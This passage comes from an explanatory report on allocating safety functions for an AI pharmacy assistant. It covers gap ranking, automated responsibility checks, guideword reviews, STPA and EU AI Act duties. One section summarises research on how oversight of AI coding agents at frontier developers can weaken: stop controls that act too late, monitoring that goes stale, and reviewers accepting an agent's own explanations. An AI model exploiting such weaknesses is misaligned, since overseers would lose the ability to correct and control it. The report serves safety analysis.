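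### Ranking and repairing the gaps

The team can rank the gaps by how bad the harm could be, how soon the function will be needed, and whether another function would still protect the patient. F6 comes first because a patient could die overnight, and no other function gets help to someone whose transfer has failed. F9 is second because bad advice could continue after staff know about it. F10 is third, but would move to the top if the model provider announced an update for next week. F8 and F12 follow, since F1 and F3 still offer some protection against a harmful dose, and F11 is last.

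The repaired rows look like this:

| Function (constructed example) | Model provider | Platform provider | Vendor | Pharmacy | Patient | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F6 Pass emergencies to a human | R | | R | A, R | | An on-call pharmacist answers at night. If nobody answers within a minute, the application code shows the emergency number |
| F8 Watch the records for harm | | R | I | A, R | | The platform provider gives named pharmacy staff access to the conversations |
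| F9 Stop the assistant | | R | R | A, R | I | The vendor and the pharmacy can both stop the assistant, but only the pharmacy can approve a restart |
| F10 Re-test after a model update | C | R | A, R | C | | The vendor tests each new version, and the gateway refuses versions that the vendor has not approved |
| F11 Report serious incidents | I | | I | A, R | | The pharmacy's safety officer writes the reports |
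| F12 Check advice against the leaflet | | | R | A | I | The application code compares doses with the leaflet, and the screen shows the relevant passage |

The pharmacy becomes solely accountable for F9 because it receives the complaints and can judge the medical danger. It takes over F12 from the patient because it supplies both the medicine and the assistant. Patients can still read the leaflet, but their safety no longer depends on a task they never accepted.

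Repairs can create new gaps. The pharmacy did some of the work for four functions before the repairs, and now it does some for six. In a first draft, the team gave F8 to the pharmacist on shift, who already approves orders and answers emergencies. On re-checking, the team found that this pharmacist would have no time to read conversations, so it gave F8 to the safety officer. It also found that the on-call pharmacist had no login for the stop control.

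The team may decide to leave a gap open, for instance if the safety officer has no deputy during a short holiday. Sommerville makes this point about an investment club whose cash account depends on one treasurer. If the members accept that risk, they do so knowingly.

The team should repeat the procedure after a model update, a change of supplier or a new staff rota. Some checks also need to run on a regular schedule. For assistants like the pharmacy's, which act after a person approves, CoSAI asks for quarterly tests of the human override mechanism, with documented results.

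### CoSAI's gap-assessment template

CoSAI's implementation playbook, an appendix to its responsibility framework, schedules gap analysis for the first two weeks. In week one, an organisation lists its AI systems, sorts its vendors by role and uses the framework's matrices to look for unclear boundaries. In week two, it compares its controls with the framework and reviews past incidents, vendor contracts and compliance with regulations. The playbook provides a template with six fields, which the pharmacy could fill in for F6:

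| Field | Entry for F6 (constructed example) |
|---|---|
| Layer (1 to 5) | 1, business and usage |
| Current state | Nobody answers transferred emergencies from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Gap severity (high, medium or low) | High |
| Primary responsible party | Pharmacy |
| Remediation timeline (days) | 7 |
| Dependencies (other layers and stakeholders) | Application layer: the vendor must route night-time transfers to the on-call telephone |

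The dependencies field is valuable because the pharmacy cannot close this gap alone. But the template starts from one technology layer, and F6 runs through several. It also has no field for the harm the gap allows, and the playbook gives no criteria for the three severity grades. A team could add fields for the safety function, the hazardous event, and the evidence that would show the gap is closed.

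CoSAI's activities focus on who owns what, but a function can fail even when its ownership is clear. The night-time gap in F6, for example, lies inside one company, and no boundary is in dispute. Staff might find the gap later, when they talk through an imagined incident in the tabletop exercises that the playbook schedules for the third month of the implementation phase.

### Which checks software can run

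Simpson built a software toolkit, RESME, that checks diagrams of responsibilities, the actors who hold them, and the resources they use and produce. By Simpson's count, RESME has automated checks for six of Sommerville's eight faults. The exceptions are duplicated and uncommunicated responsibilities, which the structure of the diagram does not directly represent.

The toolkit has five kinds of check:

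- An unassignment check flags a responsibility that has no actor to carry it out, or a resource that nothing produces.
- An overload check flags an actor needed for more responsibilities than a set threshold, initially four. Users can give demanding tasks extra weight.
- A reliance check lists everyone on whom an actor depends, directly or through a chain of resources.
- A criticality check counts how many responsibilities would fail if a given actor, resource or responsibility were unavailable.
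- A discharge check works out which responsibilities can be completed, including those with alternatives such as "either of these two actors".

Users can also switch off an actor or a resource and run the checks again to see what else fails. A person still has to compare the list that the reliance check produces with the management structure to find an authority fault.

The overload threshold would flag only the vendor in the pharmacy's original matrix, because the vendor does some of the work for five functions. That warning means little, because code does much of the vendor's work and can serve many patients at once. The pharmacist on shift has only two functions, F5 and F6, and stays well below the threshold, but may have to leave a queue of orders to answer an overdose.

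Software can detect more gaps if the tables include more information. The team could add a column for the resources each function needs, and enter "conversations that pharmacy staff can read" for F8. Nothing in the original design produces that resource, so an unassignment check would flag it. Columns for staffed hours and for the date the owner accepted the function would let the software flag F6 and F12 as well. Somebody still has to know what to enter. If the team writes only "conversation logs" for F8, the software will find that F7 produces them and report no fault.

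Tools that trace requirements can automate much of step 4. NASA's software engineering guidance describes tracing down from a requirement to the design and test results, and up from a failed test to a requirement that may be incomplete or unclear. *Automated SysML-Based Verification of Discipline-Specific Models* (2026) describes a process that runs test cases defined in SysML against engineering models and links the results to the requirements behind them. These tests cover the order and timing of events as well as numerical limits, so one could check R5a, which allows the order system to release a refill only after a pharmacist's approval.

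Language models may help with errors of meaning, which ordinary rules miss. Aryashad and Jin (2026), in *A Validated Dataset and Benchmark for Coherent Multi-Diagram SysML Models*, gave three models sets of five diagrams. Each set described one system and included one diagram that had been damaged, for example by deleting a link, reversing it or removing a requirement. The best model repaired 64.3% of such errors, although it had a description of the system and four intact diagrams for comparison. Detection rates may be higher, because a repair counted only if the model restored the damaged part exactly and changed nothing else. But a gap analysis has to catch errors like a deleted link between a function and its component, so people should review both what a model reports and what it passes.

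### Measured results

No study described here measured what share of a system's responsibility gaps these checks find. To measure it, researchers would need a system whose gaps they already knew, or a long record of later failures. The pharmacy's gaps are constructed, so they can't show how many real gaps the checks would find.

The closest results come from Simpson's analysis of the 100-plus-page Hunterston plan. The unassignment check flagged two responsibilities without an actor: disposing of evacuees' contaminated clothing, and providing showers and replacement clothes. It also flagged three cases in which the plan used a resource that nothing in it produced. The overload check, with a threshold of three, flagged five actors.

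Simpson considered both unassigned responsibilities real weaknesses, since each agency might think the task belonged to another. Agencies probably prepare the missing resources, including tablets to protect the thyroid, before an emergency. Most of the overload warnings also had innocent explanations. For example, the site emergency controller had several tasks but would do them one after another. The clearest concern was the strategic co-ordinator, who had to set up and chair several working groups at about the same time, though staff would probably help.

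The criticality check also revealed a weakness that a count of owners would miss. The whole plan depended on a declaration of an off-site emergency, which only the site controller or a deputy could make. Nine years later, the 2015 edition still had no alternative. It did have a wider distribution list and no longer included the Ministry of Defence, which resolved some of the problems Simpson had found by reading the plan.

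Two emergency exercises provide a partial comparison with the automated checks. The most serious problem in the exercises was communication. In one, agencies in the same control room could not exchange messages electronically and passed them on carbon paper. The automated checks had not flagged this because the plan did not describe the channels that agencies would use. Neither exercise tested the centres for evacuees, where the checks had found the two unassigned responsibilities, so the exercises could not confirm those findings.

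Simpson also analysed the system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision, and discussed the results with one pilot and one air traffic controller. The toolkit flagged the warning unit as overloaded because the diagram divided its work into many separate responsibilities, but the pilot had never doubted that the unit could cope. The toolkit also flagged the pilot flying the aircraft. The controller agreed that pilots were probably overloaded but doubted that this would stop them from resolving the situation.

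Evidence from requirements tracing shows that the tables themselves are often poor. *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Mader, Jones and colleagues, 2013) evaluated 10 submissions that manufacturers had prepared for the US Food and Drug Administration, and concluded that tracing information is often weak enough to cast doubt on a product. The organisers of a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, reported similar deficiencies in projects subject to guidelines for cars, aircraft, medical devices and space systems. All the projects had tried to follow the guidelines, but some paths and links were missing, others were redundant, and the level of detail made it hard to judge whether the links helped in evaluating safety.

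## Finding gaps the tables cannot show

The checks in the previous section found six gaps, all in rows already in the table. If the team had left "pass emergencies to a human" off its list of twelve functions, counting accountable parties would not have revealed the omission, and the interviewers would have had no row to ask about. The team therefore also needs a way to find unlisted functions.

Safety engineers have two methods that suit systems made of people, ordinary software and learned models. In a guideword review, they combine each task with each word from a fixed set, such as "late" or "missing", and discuss the possible consequences. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they map who controls what and work out how each command could become dangerous.

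### Guidewords and the Scottish election count

Guidewords come from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the chemical company ICI developed. Engineers go through a process and combine each step with a standard word. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), a study of a care robot, gives "more", "less" and "reverse" as examples. For a coolant pipe, "less" prompts engineers to ask what could reduce the flow, what would happen next and what could prevent it.

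Lock, Storer and Sommerville (2009), in *Responsibility Modelling for Risk Analysis*, applied the idea to responsibilities. They thought HAZOP focused too much on low-level technical steps to cover human behaviour. Their six keywords are *early*, *late*, *never*, *incapable*, *insufficient* and *impaired*. Analysts attach a keyword to a responsibility, a resource or the link between them, then record the conditions that could arise, the risk, the consequences and a recommended action. They rate risks only as low, medium or high, so people can take part without knowing an industry's risk metrics.

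Attaching keywords to links distinguishes a person who receives equipment too late from one who has it in time but uses it too late. The consequences can be the same, but only the second person might be accountable. In the pharmacy, if the platform provider takes a month to give the safety officer access to the conversations, F8 fails for that month through no fault of the officer.

Lock and colleagues tried the method on the 2007 Scottish elections, which they had attended as accredited observers. Machines scanned the paper ballots, and people adjudicated the ones the software could not interpret. Adjudication had two safeguards: two operators worked on each decision, and officials from the political parties watched. Both safeguards stayed in place but failed as the operators got used to the work and sped up to about two seconds per ballot. Party officials often could not query a decision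 before the next ballot appeared, and the software let operators go back only one ballot.

A responsibility matrix for the count could have listed an owner for both safeguards and still left out the function they depended on, keeping the pace slow enough for people to object. It would also have left out the strain on the returning officers, who oversaw the count. Their responsibilities were much the same as in a manual count, but their workload rose dramatically, partly because folds in the paper produced lines that the scanners misread. In Edinburgh, the number of adjudications crashed the ballot database, and the count stopped until the next day.

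Lock and colleagues believe their models could have revealed many of these problems before the election, but they built the models afterwards, when they already knew what had gone wrong.

### Seven guidewords for AI systems

In *What's my role?* (2024), Ryan, Porter and colleagues adapted the method for AI systems whose failure could harm people. Their diagrams contain actors (people, institutions or AI systems), occurrences (decisions, actions or omissions) and resources (things that actors produce or use, such as datasets or warnings). Labelled arrows show who uses a resource, who is subordinate to whom, and which of the four senses of responsibility connects an actor to an occurrence.

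Analysts first list the people and systems involved in daily operation and everything they rely on, then work backwards to the development tasks that produced those things. Working backwards can add functions to the list, because an analyst who starts from a warning on a screen has to ask who built the detector, who collected its training data and who checked the software tools.

Next, a team of specialists goes through the diagram with seven guidewords. The last column of the table shows how they apply to F5, the pharmacist's approval of orders.

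| Guideword | When it applies | Question about F5 (constructed example) |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient or partial | The task happens but does not fully meet its requirements | What if the pharmacist approves an order after a glance? |
| Misassigned | The actor is unsuitable for the task | What if a trainee covers the desk? |
| Overloaded | The actor has too many tasks, or tasks that are too burdensome | What if orders arrive faster than anyone can read them? |
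| Duplicated or conflicting | Several actors perform the same or similar tasks | What if one pharmacist approves an order that another has rejected? |
| Missing | The task does not happen | What if an order bypasses the queue? |
| Early, late or out of order | The timing or sequence causes a problem | What if approval comes before the doctor's latest change of dose? |
| Incorrect | The actor does the task wrongly | What if the pharmacist opens another patient's record? |

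Some of the guidewords overlap with Sommerville's vulnerabilities, but others cover ways to do a properly assigned task badly. If the team finds that nothing would prevent or reveal one of these failures, it has a candidate for a new function.

### The Tempe collision

The first of Ryan and colleagues' two cases is the 2018 Uber collision in Tempe, Arizona, which killed Elaine Herzberg. They drew one diagram of the roles as they stood before the accident and another that adds what investigators found.

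Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road. The vehicle's software kept reclassifying what it detected, and each time, it lost the information about her path. It therefore could not predict her movement correctly, and its warning came late. In the second diagram, the task "warning of collision" becomes "(late) warning of collision". An earlier warning would have given the distracted safety driver more time to react.

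The diagram also connects the late warning to Uber's weak risk analysis. The company had underestimated automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention as trust in a machine grows, and did little to monitor whether the driver was watching the road. Ryan and colleagues list seven findings that contributed to the accident:

| Finding | Actor | Liability |
|---|---|---|
| Inattentive driver | Safety driver | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
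| Limited monitoring of the driver's attention | Uber | Not tested |
| Weak risk analysis of experimental systems | Uber | Not tested |
| Deactivated automatic braking | Uber | Not tested |
| Poor safety culture | Uber | Not tested |
| Lack of state and federal oversight | Regulators and lawmakers | None |
| Illegal crossing of the road | Pedestrian | None |

Courts never examined Uber's part, since the company faced no charges and settled the family's civil claim out of court.

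In a responsibility matrix, "watch the road" would have had one owner, the safety driver, so none of the counts would have revealed a gap. The guidewords point to a second function, checking that the driver is watching, which the company performed poorly. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that they already knew the findings, so the case shows that the notation can describe an accident, but not that it would have predicted one.

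### The diabetes predictor and the liability sink

The second case concerns an AI tool that Ryan and colleagues were still developing. It estimates whether a patient with type II diabetes has a high or low risk of a related illness, or of an event such as a heart attack, within six months. A clinician sees the estimate during a consultation, treats it as a second opinion and may overrule it.

The review found two tasks without an owner. One was to assure the software tools used to build the predictor. Many developers had written these tools, not necessarily for safety-critical use, and the team might not have access to the source code. A bug in the tools could go unnoticed and distort the predictions in daily use. The other task was to develop good practice for AI in medical devices, because there was no established guidance yet. The predictor's developer could assess the tools, but a single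 project cannot set good practice for the whole field.

The team also proposed a mitigation for each problem it found with the guidewords. For four of the seven problems in the published extract, the mitigation relies partly on the clinician giving priority to clinical expertise. Four also rely on the tool's explanations, which list the patient data that most influenced a prediction. Yet the review found that these explanations may add little, because some data can have a similar influence whether the predicted risk is high or low. The clinician therefore has to compensate for flaws in the training data and the model, possibly with little help from the explanations, and consultations may take longer.

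Ryan and colleagues fear that the clinician will become a "liability sink", a person who absorbs the blame for an AI system's outputs without having created them, and perhaps without understanding them well. The idea is close to the "moral crumple zone" from the Tempe case. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern. If a medical chatbot recommends a medicine that a patient should not take, people blame the nurse whose job was to catch the error.

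The pharmacy could create a liability sink in the same way. Having the pharmacist check seems like an easy remedy for a dangerous answer, a confused record or a wrong quantity. The team should therefore group its proposed mitigations by who must carry them out and see how much work each person gains. Otherwise, it may rely on the same tired employee to cover every gap.

Evidence for the method is limited. Ryan and colleagues cite expert and peer review, along with the missing tasks they found in their own project. They say further validation would have to show that the method identifies real responsibility problems and helps fix them. One test would be to compare the diagram with a later accident, but they would have to wait for one to happen, since causing one would be neither practical nor ethical.

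### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Guideword reviews start from tasks, so the result depends on which tasks are in the diagram. STPA instead starts from the outcomes people want to avoid. Nancy Leveson developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and engineers use it in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry. Its premise is that accidents happen when nobody keeps a system within safe limits, which can occur even if no component breaks.

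Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

1. Analysts list the *losses* that stakeholders find unacceptable and the *hazards* that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. This is broader than the IEC's "potential source of harm". Turning a hazard round gives a *constraint*, a condition that the system must always satisfy.
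2. They draw the *control structure*. Controllers, which can be people, teams or programs, send control actions to the processes below them and receive feedback.
3. They look for *unsafe control actions*. A controller may fail to give a command, give one that causes a hazard, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply it for the wrong duration.
4. They work out *loss scenarios*, the causes that could lead to each unsafe control action.

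Analysts then turn the findings into requirements. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, these can include timing limits, confirmation steps and interface changes, and analysts can word them to be testable. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) adds that each requirement can be traced to a specific hazard and loss. The pharmacy then has a reason for each new row and can see what deleting it would put at risk.

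### STPA applied to the pharmacist's approval

In the constructed example, the team applies STPA to F5 to avoid two losses: harm from a wrong medicine or quantity, and harm to a patient who goes without a medicine. One hazard is that an order leaves the pharmacy before a pharmacist has really checked it. The matching constraint is that no order leaves without such a check.

The team then draws the control structure. The assistant puts orders in a queue. The pharmacist sees each order beside the patient's record and approves or rejects it in the order system. A manager sets the staff rota and an hourly order target, and sees how many orders the pharmacy sends out. The drawing has arrows from the assistant to the queue but none back, which means that neither the pharmacist nor the manager can tell the assistant to slow down.

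| How the approval can be unsafe | Constructed example |
|---|---|
| The pharmacist does not give it | A patient runs out of insulin while the refill waits in the queue |
| The pharmacist gives it and causes a hazard | The pharmacist approves a wrong quantity |
| The timing or order is wrong | The pharmacist approves a refill before a doctor's change of dose reaches the record |
| It lasts too long | A standing approval for monthly refills continues after the doctor has ended the treatment |

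Next, the team asks what could lead a competent pharmacist to approve a wrong quantity. The screen might show the wrong record, two medicines might have similar names, or the pharmacist might have too little time. Suppose a proper review takes three minutes, so one pharmacist can review 20 orders an hour. When patients ordered refills by telephone, about 12 orders an hour came in. Because the assistant is convenient, the number rises to 30.

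If the pharmacist keeps reviewing properly, 80 orders will be waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift, and some patients may run out of medicine. If the pharmacist clears the queue instead, each order gets two minutes, and the manager's target rewards that choice. Every order still receives a named pharmacist's approval, so the system passes the test for R5a, and both the assistant and the order system are working as designed.

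The pharmacy also needs some spare capacity. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one pharmacist, random arrivals and varying review times, the average time from an order's arrival to its approval is

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of orders the pharmacist can review per hour and λ is the number that arrive per hour, provided that λ is smaller than μ. With μ = 20, the average is 15 minutes at 16 orders an hour but a full hour at 19. At 20 or more, the queue has no stable length and tends to keep growing.

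The analysis reveals a function that is missing from the original twelve: F13, keep the approval queue small enough for real review. The team can now enter it in all three of the tables it uses to look for gaps:

| Table | New row for F13 (constructed example) |
|---|---|
| Functional allocation | Order system, which counts waiting orders; application code, which stops the assistant from accepting more |
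| Requirement allocation | R13: the assistant accepts no routine refill while more than 10 orders per pharmacist on duty are waiting. Verified by a test with a simulated rush |
| Responsibility matrix | Pharmacy A and R, for the limit and the rota; vendor R, for the code |

With 10 orders at three minutes each, the wait is about half an hour. But the new limit is itself a control action that can be unsafe. The assistant could turn away a patient who has one day of insulin left, so urgent refills need a separate route to a pharmacist. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software with machine-learning components, likewise has analysts repeat the process after they change the control structure.

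The interviews in the previous section might have exposed part of this problem, since they include a question about whether each owner has enough time. A pharmacist could have answered that F5 was becoming impossible. The obvious fix would have been to add a second pharmacist, which helps only until orders approach 40 an hour. The control structure shows the team that nobody controls how fast the assistant creates work.

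### What analysts found when they applied STPA to AI

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues give the most detailed recent example in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). They studied a generic company that develops frontier AI models and uses AI agents to write its own code. They reconstructed the company's safeguards from public documents by companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, so their findings do not describe any one company.

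Alongside STPA, they used a related method, STECA, which looks for gaps in an early description of a system. It produced about 50 findings. Four control actions had no named party to carry them out:

- keeping access policies up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and writing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI
- reporting incidents

The documents also named a controller who could expand a model's deployment, but none who could reduce it. They described safeguards such as access controls and sandboxes (restricted environments for running code) without identifying who wrote the policies these enforce. Carlucci and colleagues note that a company may have internal owners it has not disclosed. The pharmacy could have a similar gap, where the vendor owns the answer filter but nobody is assigned to revise its settings when new medicines come on the market.

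Several findings concerned capacity and speed. One was a mismatch between the volume of code changes and the time available for human review, the same kind that leads to F13. Carlucci and colleagues also used STPA to identify the danger that staff could stop an AI agent only after it had produced harmful outputs. The staff might recognise the problem but have to wait for a slow decision process, or the warning might sit in a queue. In either case, the stop control could work perfectly and still not prevent those outputs.

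They used a third method, FRAM, to study how controls can weaken through ordinary use. Permission exceptions pile up, and staff remove alerts that have never caught anything. Monitoring calibrated to an old model can become unreliable as soon as a new one replaces it. An agent's code can gradually become part of the standard people use to judge its later work. When an agent submits code with an explanation, a careful reviewer may confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

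The pharmacist could make that last mistake if the assistant attached a note such as "same dose as last month" to each order. The team might prevent this by showing the note only after the pharmacist has compared the order with the record. They would have to test whether this improves the reviews or only adds a click.

Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data to confirm that any of these problems occur. They also say that other analysts could reasonably draw a different control structure and find different hazards. Some of the scenarios came from language models, and this may have influenced what the researchers considered. The researchers declined to rank their findings because they could not estimate likelihood or severity from the public record.

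Other researchers have applied the method to different parts of AI development:

- *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA for AI development and operation. Its guidelines are meant to help analysts trace a harm to the people who can mitigate it, which is the information a responsibility matrix needs.
- Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, provide prompts for finding AI-specific causes in each part of a control loop. They tried the prompts on a fictional intelligence agency that monitors chats with AI agents. Their work deals with a simple control system and does not fully cover several interacting agents or systems without a single controller.
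- *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) turns STPA on AI tools that help engineers analyse hazards. It found that such a tool could call a language model without logging the call, or email a report while errors remained unresolved. Each hazard led to a new safety constraint.

A pharmacy that used a language model to search for gaps would need similar constraints. For example, it could require a record of which model version produced each finding and block any report that still contains errors.

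Mylius applied STPA to a proposed set of safeguards for an AI agent and concluded that STPA can identify causes that unstructured reviews may miss. None of these studies compared a team using STPA with a team not using it on the same AI system, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The best figure comes from outside AI, in a pilot at Google where, according to Mylius, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an online service. Doing the analysis in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

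That effort is modest for Google but could be large for a small vendor. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* calls STPA labour-intensive and dependent on experts. The pharmacy could start with the control actions that could cause the worst harm, such as approving an order, transferring an emergency and stopping the assistant.

### When every component meets its specification

Kroll and colleagues raise an objection that applies to any table of components. They argue that safety is an emergent property that arises from interactions between people, technology and organisations, so accidents can happen even when every component follows its specification. On this view, benchmark scores, filters and guard models may all be necessary, but perfect results for each would not show that the whole system is safe.

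A subsystem's good record in one system may not carry over to another, as happened with Boeing's 737 MAX 8. Boeing added a subsystem to the airliner and argued to regulators that its successful use in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. But the airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

The pharmacy could have an accident of this kind. Suppose a doctor lowers a patient's dose at noon, and the records database receives dose changes overnight, as its specification allows. At 3 p.m. the assistant prepares a refill at the old dose. The pharmacist compares the order with the record, finds that they match and approves it. The order system confirms that the approval is valid and releases the medicine. Requirements R5a and R5b are both satisfied, yet the patient receives too high a dose.

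As the objection says, no check on the existing rows would find this fault, but an analyst who uses STPA can find it by asking how an approval could come at the wrong time. The analyst could then add a requirement, R5c, that the order system hold a refill until it has checked for changes made since the last database update. The team can allocate R5c to the order system and the records database, and test it by changing a prescription after the assistant has prepared an order. Once the team has described a dangerous interaction, it can add a row for preventing that interaction and assign the row an owner.

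This reply works only for interactions that somebody thinks of. Kroll and colleagues describe a US health-care model that used patients' past costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients had lower costs than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would introduce it. A hazard analysis might have helped, but it also depends on what the analysts notice. That is a reason to include people who know the patients as well as people who know the software.

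Other causes of accidents are hard to put in a table. Kroll and colleagues list permanent haste, incentives that reward growth over safety, and workplaces where employees hide bad news. They also warn that documentation helps only if people use it to make decisions, and that a large volume of irrelevant or incorrect records can be worse than none. An organisation could run STPA every year and add the results to its tables without changing how it works.

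One of their examples does suggest how a table can help against such pressure. In site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep online services running, managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate. If a service exceeds that "error budget", engineers can delay new features without arguing the case again each time. Managers can often override the limit, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards.

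F13 needs the same kind of agreement because the limit of 10 waiting orders will cost the pharmacy sales on busy days. The pharmacist can rely on the limit if the managers have accepted those lost sales beforehand and recorded who may raise it. Otherwise, a shift manager could raise the limit to 50 on the first busy Monday, and the row for F13 would still list an owner.

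## What the law assigns to developers, deployers and users

So far, the pharmacy and its suppliers have assigned safety functions by agreement, but the law assigns some functions regardless of what they agree. In the European Union, the AI Act imposes duties on most of the parties behind an AI system, while new US state laws impose them mainly on the largest model developers. If no statute assigns a function, a court may decide who was responsible for it after a customer suffers a loss.

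### The AI Act as an allocation table

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use, and general-purpose models, such as large language models, according to their capabilities. A provider develops a system or model and puts it on the market. A deployer uses a system professionally and under its own authority. Apart from bans, the strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, whose use can seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights.

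The European Commission publishes the Act article by article, including *Article 25* on the supply chain, *Article 26* on deployers and *Article 53* on general-purpose models. Together with Articles 16 and 55, they form a rough responsibility matrix:

| Role in the Act | In the constructed example | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model (Article 53) | Model provider | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content | August 2025 |
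| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk (Article 55) | Model provider, if its model is among the most capable | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk system (Article 16) | Vendor | Manage risks, document the system, build in logging and human oversight, ensure accuracy and security, have the system's conformity assessed | December 2027 or August 2028 |
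| Deployer of a high-risk system (Article 26) | Pharmacy | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep logs, suspend use if there is a risk, report serious incidents | As for Article 16 |
| Supplier to a high-risk system (Article 25) | Platform provider and model provider | Agree in writing what information, access and help the system's provider will get | As for Article 16 |
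| User | Patient | None | |

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) explains this division by four principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Model providers control the training data and built-in safeguards, and can foresee generic risks such as disinformation. Deployers control who uses the system, for what tasks, and whether a person checks the results. The pharmacy's team used a similar test to choose its accountable parties.

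The patient's row is empty because a deployer has to act in a professional capacity. The Act therefore has no counterpart to the pharmacy's original assignment of F12, which made patients check the assistant's advice against the leaflet.

### Duties that apply now and duties that the EU has postponed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed its high-risk rules. The rules for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, which according to the National Law Review include medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

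One reason was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows the Act's harmonised standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

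The amended *Article 113* postpones all of Articles 16, 25 and 26. The pharmacy therefore has no duty under the Act to monitor its assistant yet, and the vendor cannot yet use Article 25 to get information from its suppliers.

Other duties already apply. Model providers have had to comply with Articles 53 and 55 since August 2025, and the provision on fining them took effect a year later. *The EU AI Act* (2026), from Data Protection Report, explains that providers and deployers of any AI system must support their staff's understanding of AI. Providers of systems that interact directly with people must also make sure those people know they are dealing with AI. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the EU did not postpone this duty.

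None of the pharmacy's thirteen functions covers that last duty. The team can add it as F14: tell patients that they are talking to an AI system. It guards against a patient mistaking the assistant's answer for a pharmacist's.

### Whether the pharmacy's assistant is high-risk

Most of the remaining duties depend on how the system is classified. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses in areas such as critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit and robot-assisted surgery. The list does not include answering questions about medicines, but the assistant could still be classified as high-risk in two ways.

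The first route to high-risk status is through medical device law. EU rules treat some software that advises on an individual's treatment as a medical device, and if such a device needs assessment by an outside body, the AI in it is high-risk. These rules probably cover an assistant that reads a patient's record and recommends a dose, but probably not one that only quotes the medicine's leaflet.

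The second is through F6. Annex III of the Act lists systems for emergency patient triage. If the vendor sold the assistant as a tool that decides which patients need urgent help, it could fall into this category, and the earlier date of December 2027 would apply. It is less clear whether the category covers an assistant that merely transfers anyone who mentions an overdose.

The vendor should settle this question before it designs the product, because a small feature can change the duties of several companies. In the constructed example, the Act bears on the functions as follows:

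| Function (constructed example) | AI Act now | If the assistant is high-risk | Left to contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 Refuse dangerous dosing advice | Model provider tells the vendor about the model's limits | Vendor ensures accuracy and robustness | How often the model may fail |
| F2 Screen incoming text | None | Vendor ensures cybersecurity | Who updates the provider's filter |
| F3 Screen answers | None | Vendor manages the risk | Which filter must block what |
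| F4 Restrict access to records | None, but data protection law applies | Vendor ensures cybersecurity | Which records the vendor may open |
| F5 Require approval of orders | None | Vendor builds in human oversight; pharmacy assigns competent staff | How the approval screen works |
| F6 Pass emergencies to a human | None | No specific duty | The whole transfer |
| F7 Record actions | None | Vendor builds in logging; vendor and pharmacy keep the logs they control | Access to the platform's logs |
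| F8 Watch the records for harm | None | Pharmacy monitors use; vendor monitors the product | Access to the conversations |
| F9 Stop the assistant | None | Vendor provides a means of stopping; pharmacy suspends use if there is a risk | Who may restart it |
| F10 Re-test after a model update | None | Vendor keeps the system compliant | Notice of updates |
| F11 Report serious incidents | Model provider, if its model has systemic risk | Pharmacy tells the vendor, then the authorities; vendor also reports | Telling the model provider |
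| F12 Check advice against the leaflet | None | No specific duty | The whole function |
| F13 Keep the approval queue small | None | Pharmacy gives overseers "the necessary support" | The vendor's limit on orders |
| F14 Tell patients that they are talking to AI | Vendor | Vendor | Wording and placement |

For now, the Act fills only the F14 row and parts of the F1 and F11 rows. If the assistant is high-risk, the Act will fill most of the other rows at least in part. F6 and F12 will still depend on whether the vendor identifies the danger in its own risk analysis, even though the team ranked F6 as the most urgent gap.

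For F9, the Act leads to the same division as the team's repair, in which the vendor has to build a way to stop the assistant and the pharmacy has to use it. For F11, Article 26 requires the deployer to report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.

The rules on logs may leave a gap. A deployer has to keep logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and the provider's duty has a similar condition. The pharmacy's logs are stored on the cloud platform in the vendor's account, so the vendor probably controls them. If only the platform provider could retrieve them, neither the vendor nor the pharmacy would have to keep them.

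F13 depends on how Article 26 is interpreted. The article requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention time. A pharmacist with 30 orders an hour could meet the first three conditions and still not have time to review the orders properly. The pharmacy could argue that a second pharmacist's help is enough "support", while a regulator could argue that the pharmacy must limit the queue.

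### How a deployer becomes a provider

Roles under the Act can change after a product is on the market. Article 25 makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of three things:

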